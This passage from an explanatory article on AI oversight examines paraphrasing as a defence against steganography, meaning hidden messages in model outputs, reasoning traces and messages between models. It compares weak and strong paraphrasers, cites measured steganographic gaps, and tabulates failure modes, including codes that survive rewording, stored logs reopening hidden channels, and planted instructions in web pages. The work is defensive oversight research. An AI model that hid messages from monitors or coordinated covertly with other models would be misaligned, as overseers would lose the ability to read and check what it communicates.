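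The provider should store both the original and the released version, linked to each other and to a record of the paraphraser and instructions used. Someone who later finds a suspicious text will have the released wording or a further rewording of it, so a search for similar text will work better against the released version than against the original.

European rules may not ensure that any of these records exist. The first draft of the code required logging "where necessary", but the final version makes it optional, according to Freshfields. The law firm PLMJ says in a note that logging suits text better than fingerprinting does but can't meet the legal requirements on its own.

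Stored originals can also reopen the channel that the paraphraser closed. If an AI agent can search its old logs, or if the developer trains the next model on them, the hidden messages still reach a model. The developer should therefore store the originals where only auditors and trusted monitors can read them. Limiting access also helps protect privacy, as does deleting the records after a fixed period.

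### A weak paraphraser or a strong one

A paraphraser too weak to read a hidden message can't deliberately keep it, but it also makes more mistakes. Roger and Greenblatt warn that if the best models become far more capable than the best model that can't hide messages, paraphrasing their output with the weaker model may lower its quality too much.

A strong paraphraser captures more of a text's meaning. Fernandez and colleagues found that larger models preserved meaning better, while smaller ones could carry stronger watermarks because their next-word predictions are less certain. But a strong model may also recognize a code and preserve it, especially if it's closely related to the model that wrote the text. A related paraphraser may also pass on its own traits if the text becomes training data.

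An overseer could combine a weak model and a strong one by having the weak model write four versions of each passage and the strong model pick the most accurate. The strong model's choice adds at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information to whatever the drafts already carry, whereas it could add far more by writing the passage itself. Over 50 passages, though, its choices could pass on up to 100 bits, so this setup suits short texts better than long traces.

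One way to compare paraphrasers is by how much they reduce the steganographic gap. Anwar and colleagues measured the gap before and after paraphrasing in the loan experiment. When the code was in the headings' capital letters, the gap was 52 percentage points in the originals, 51 after the mild rewrite and 13 after the aggressive one. When the code was in a favorable or unfavorable view of the facts, the gap was 28, 29 and 30 points respectively, so neither paraphraser reduced it. The sentinel's accuracy hardly changed, so the gap for the headings shrank because the receiver did worse.

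A gap below zero doesn't prove that the code is gone. When the code was the choice between synonyms, the aggressive rewrite lowered the gap from 28 to −32 because the receiver, which had never been trained on paraphrased text, still relied on the code after it had become misleading.

For ordinary prose, a weak paraphraser is usually the safer choice. For technical text, where a weak model's mistakes would be harmful, a strong model from a different developer may be better if it passes the same tests. If neither keeps enough detail, the overseer can leave the text unchanged and limit what the text's next reader can do.

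### Placements compared

| What gets reworded | Benefit to the overseer | Main failure | Warning sign | Test to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User prompts | Breaks jailbreak strings | Fluent harmful requests survive | The model refuses more ordinary requests | Attacks designed against the paraphraser, plus harmless prompts that sound dangerous |
| Web pages and emails that an agent reads | Breaks strings of odd tokens | Planted instructions keep their meaning | The agent acts in ways the user's request doesn't explain | Fluent planted instructions, refined with the paraphraser running |
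| Reasoning trace, block by block | Disrupts codes that the model would use later | Errors build up | The model keeps correcting earlier steps | The same model with rewritten blocks and with unchanged blocks |
| A monitor's copy of the trace | Makes odd language easier to read | Exact figures and revealing words disappear | The monitor flags fewer rewrites than originals | The same monitor on both versions, at the same false-positive rate |
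| Messages between models | Disrupts secret coordination | Signals in meaning get through | The models coordinate better than the visible content explains | The steganographic gap before and after rewording, with planted signals of each type |
| Finished answers for users | Removes hidden wording signals | The provider's watermark disappears | The provider's detector misses released answers | Watermark detection and content checks on the released version |
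| Training data | Weakens a teacher's traits and word triggers | Traits survive, or the paraphraser adds its own | The student has preferences that its base model lacked | Students trained on both versions, tested for related traits too |
| Test questions | Exposes memorized wording | The paraphraser damages questions | Scores fall as much on new questions as on old ones | New questions reworded by the same paraphraser |
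| Published text, reworded by whoever holds it | None | Watermarks and stylistic clues disappear | Many texts score just below the detector's threshold | Detection before and after rewording by a paraphraser trained against the detector |
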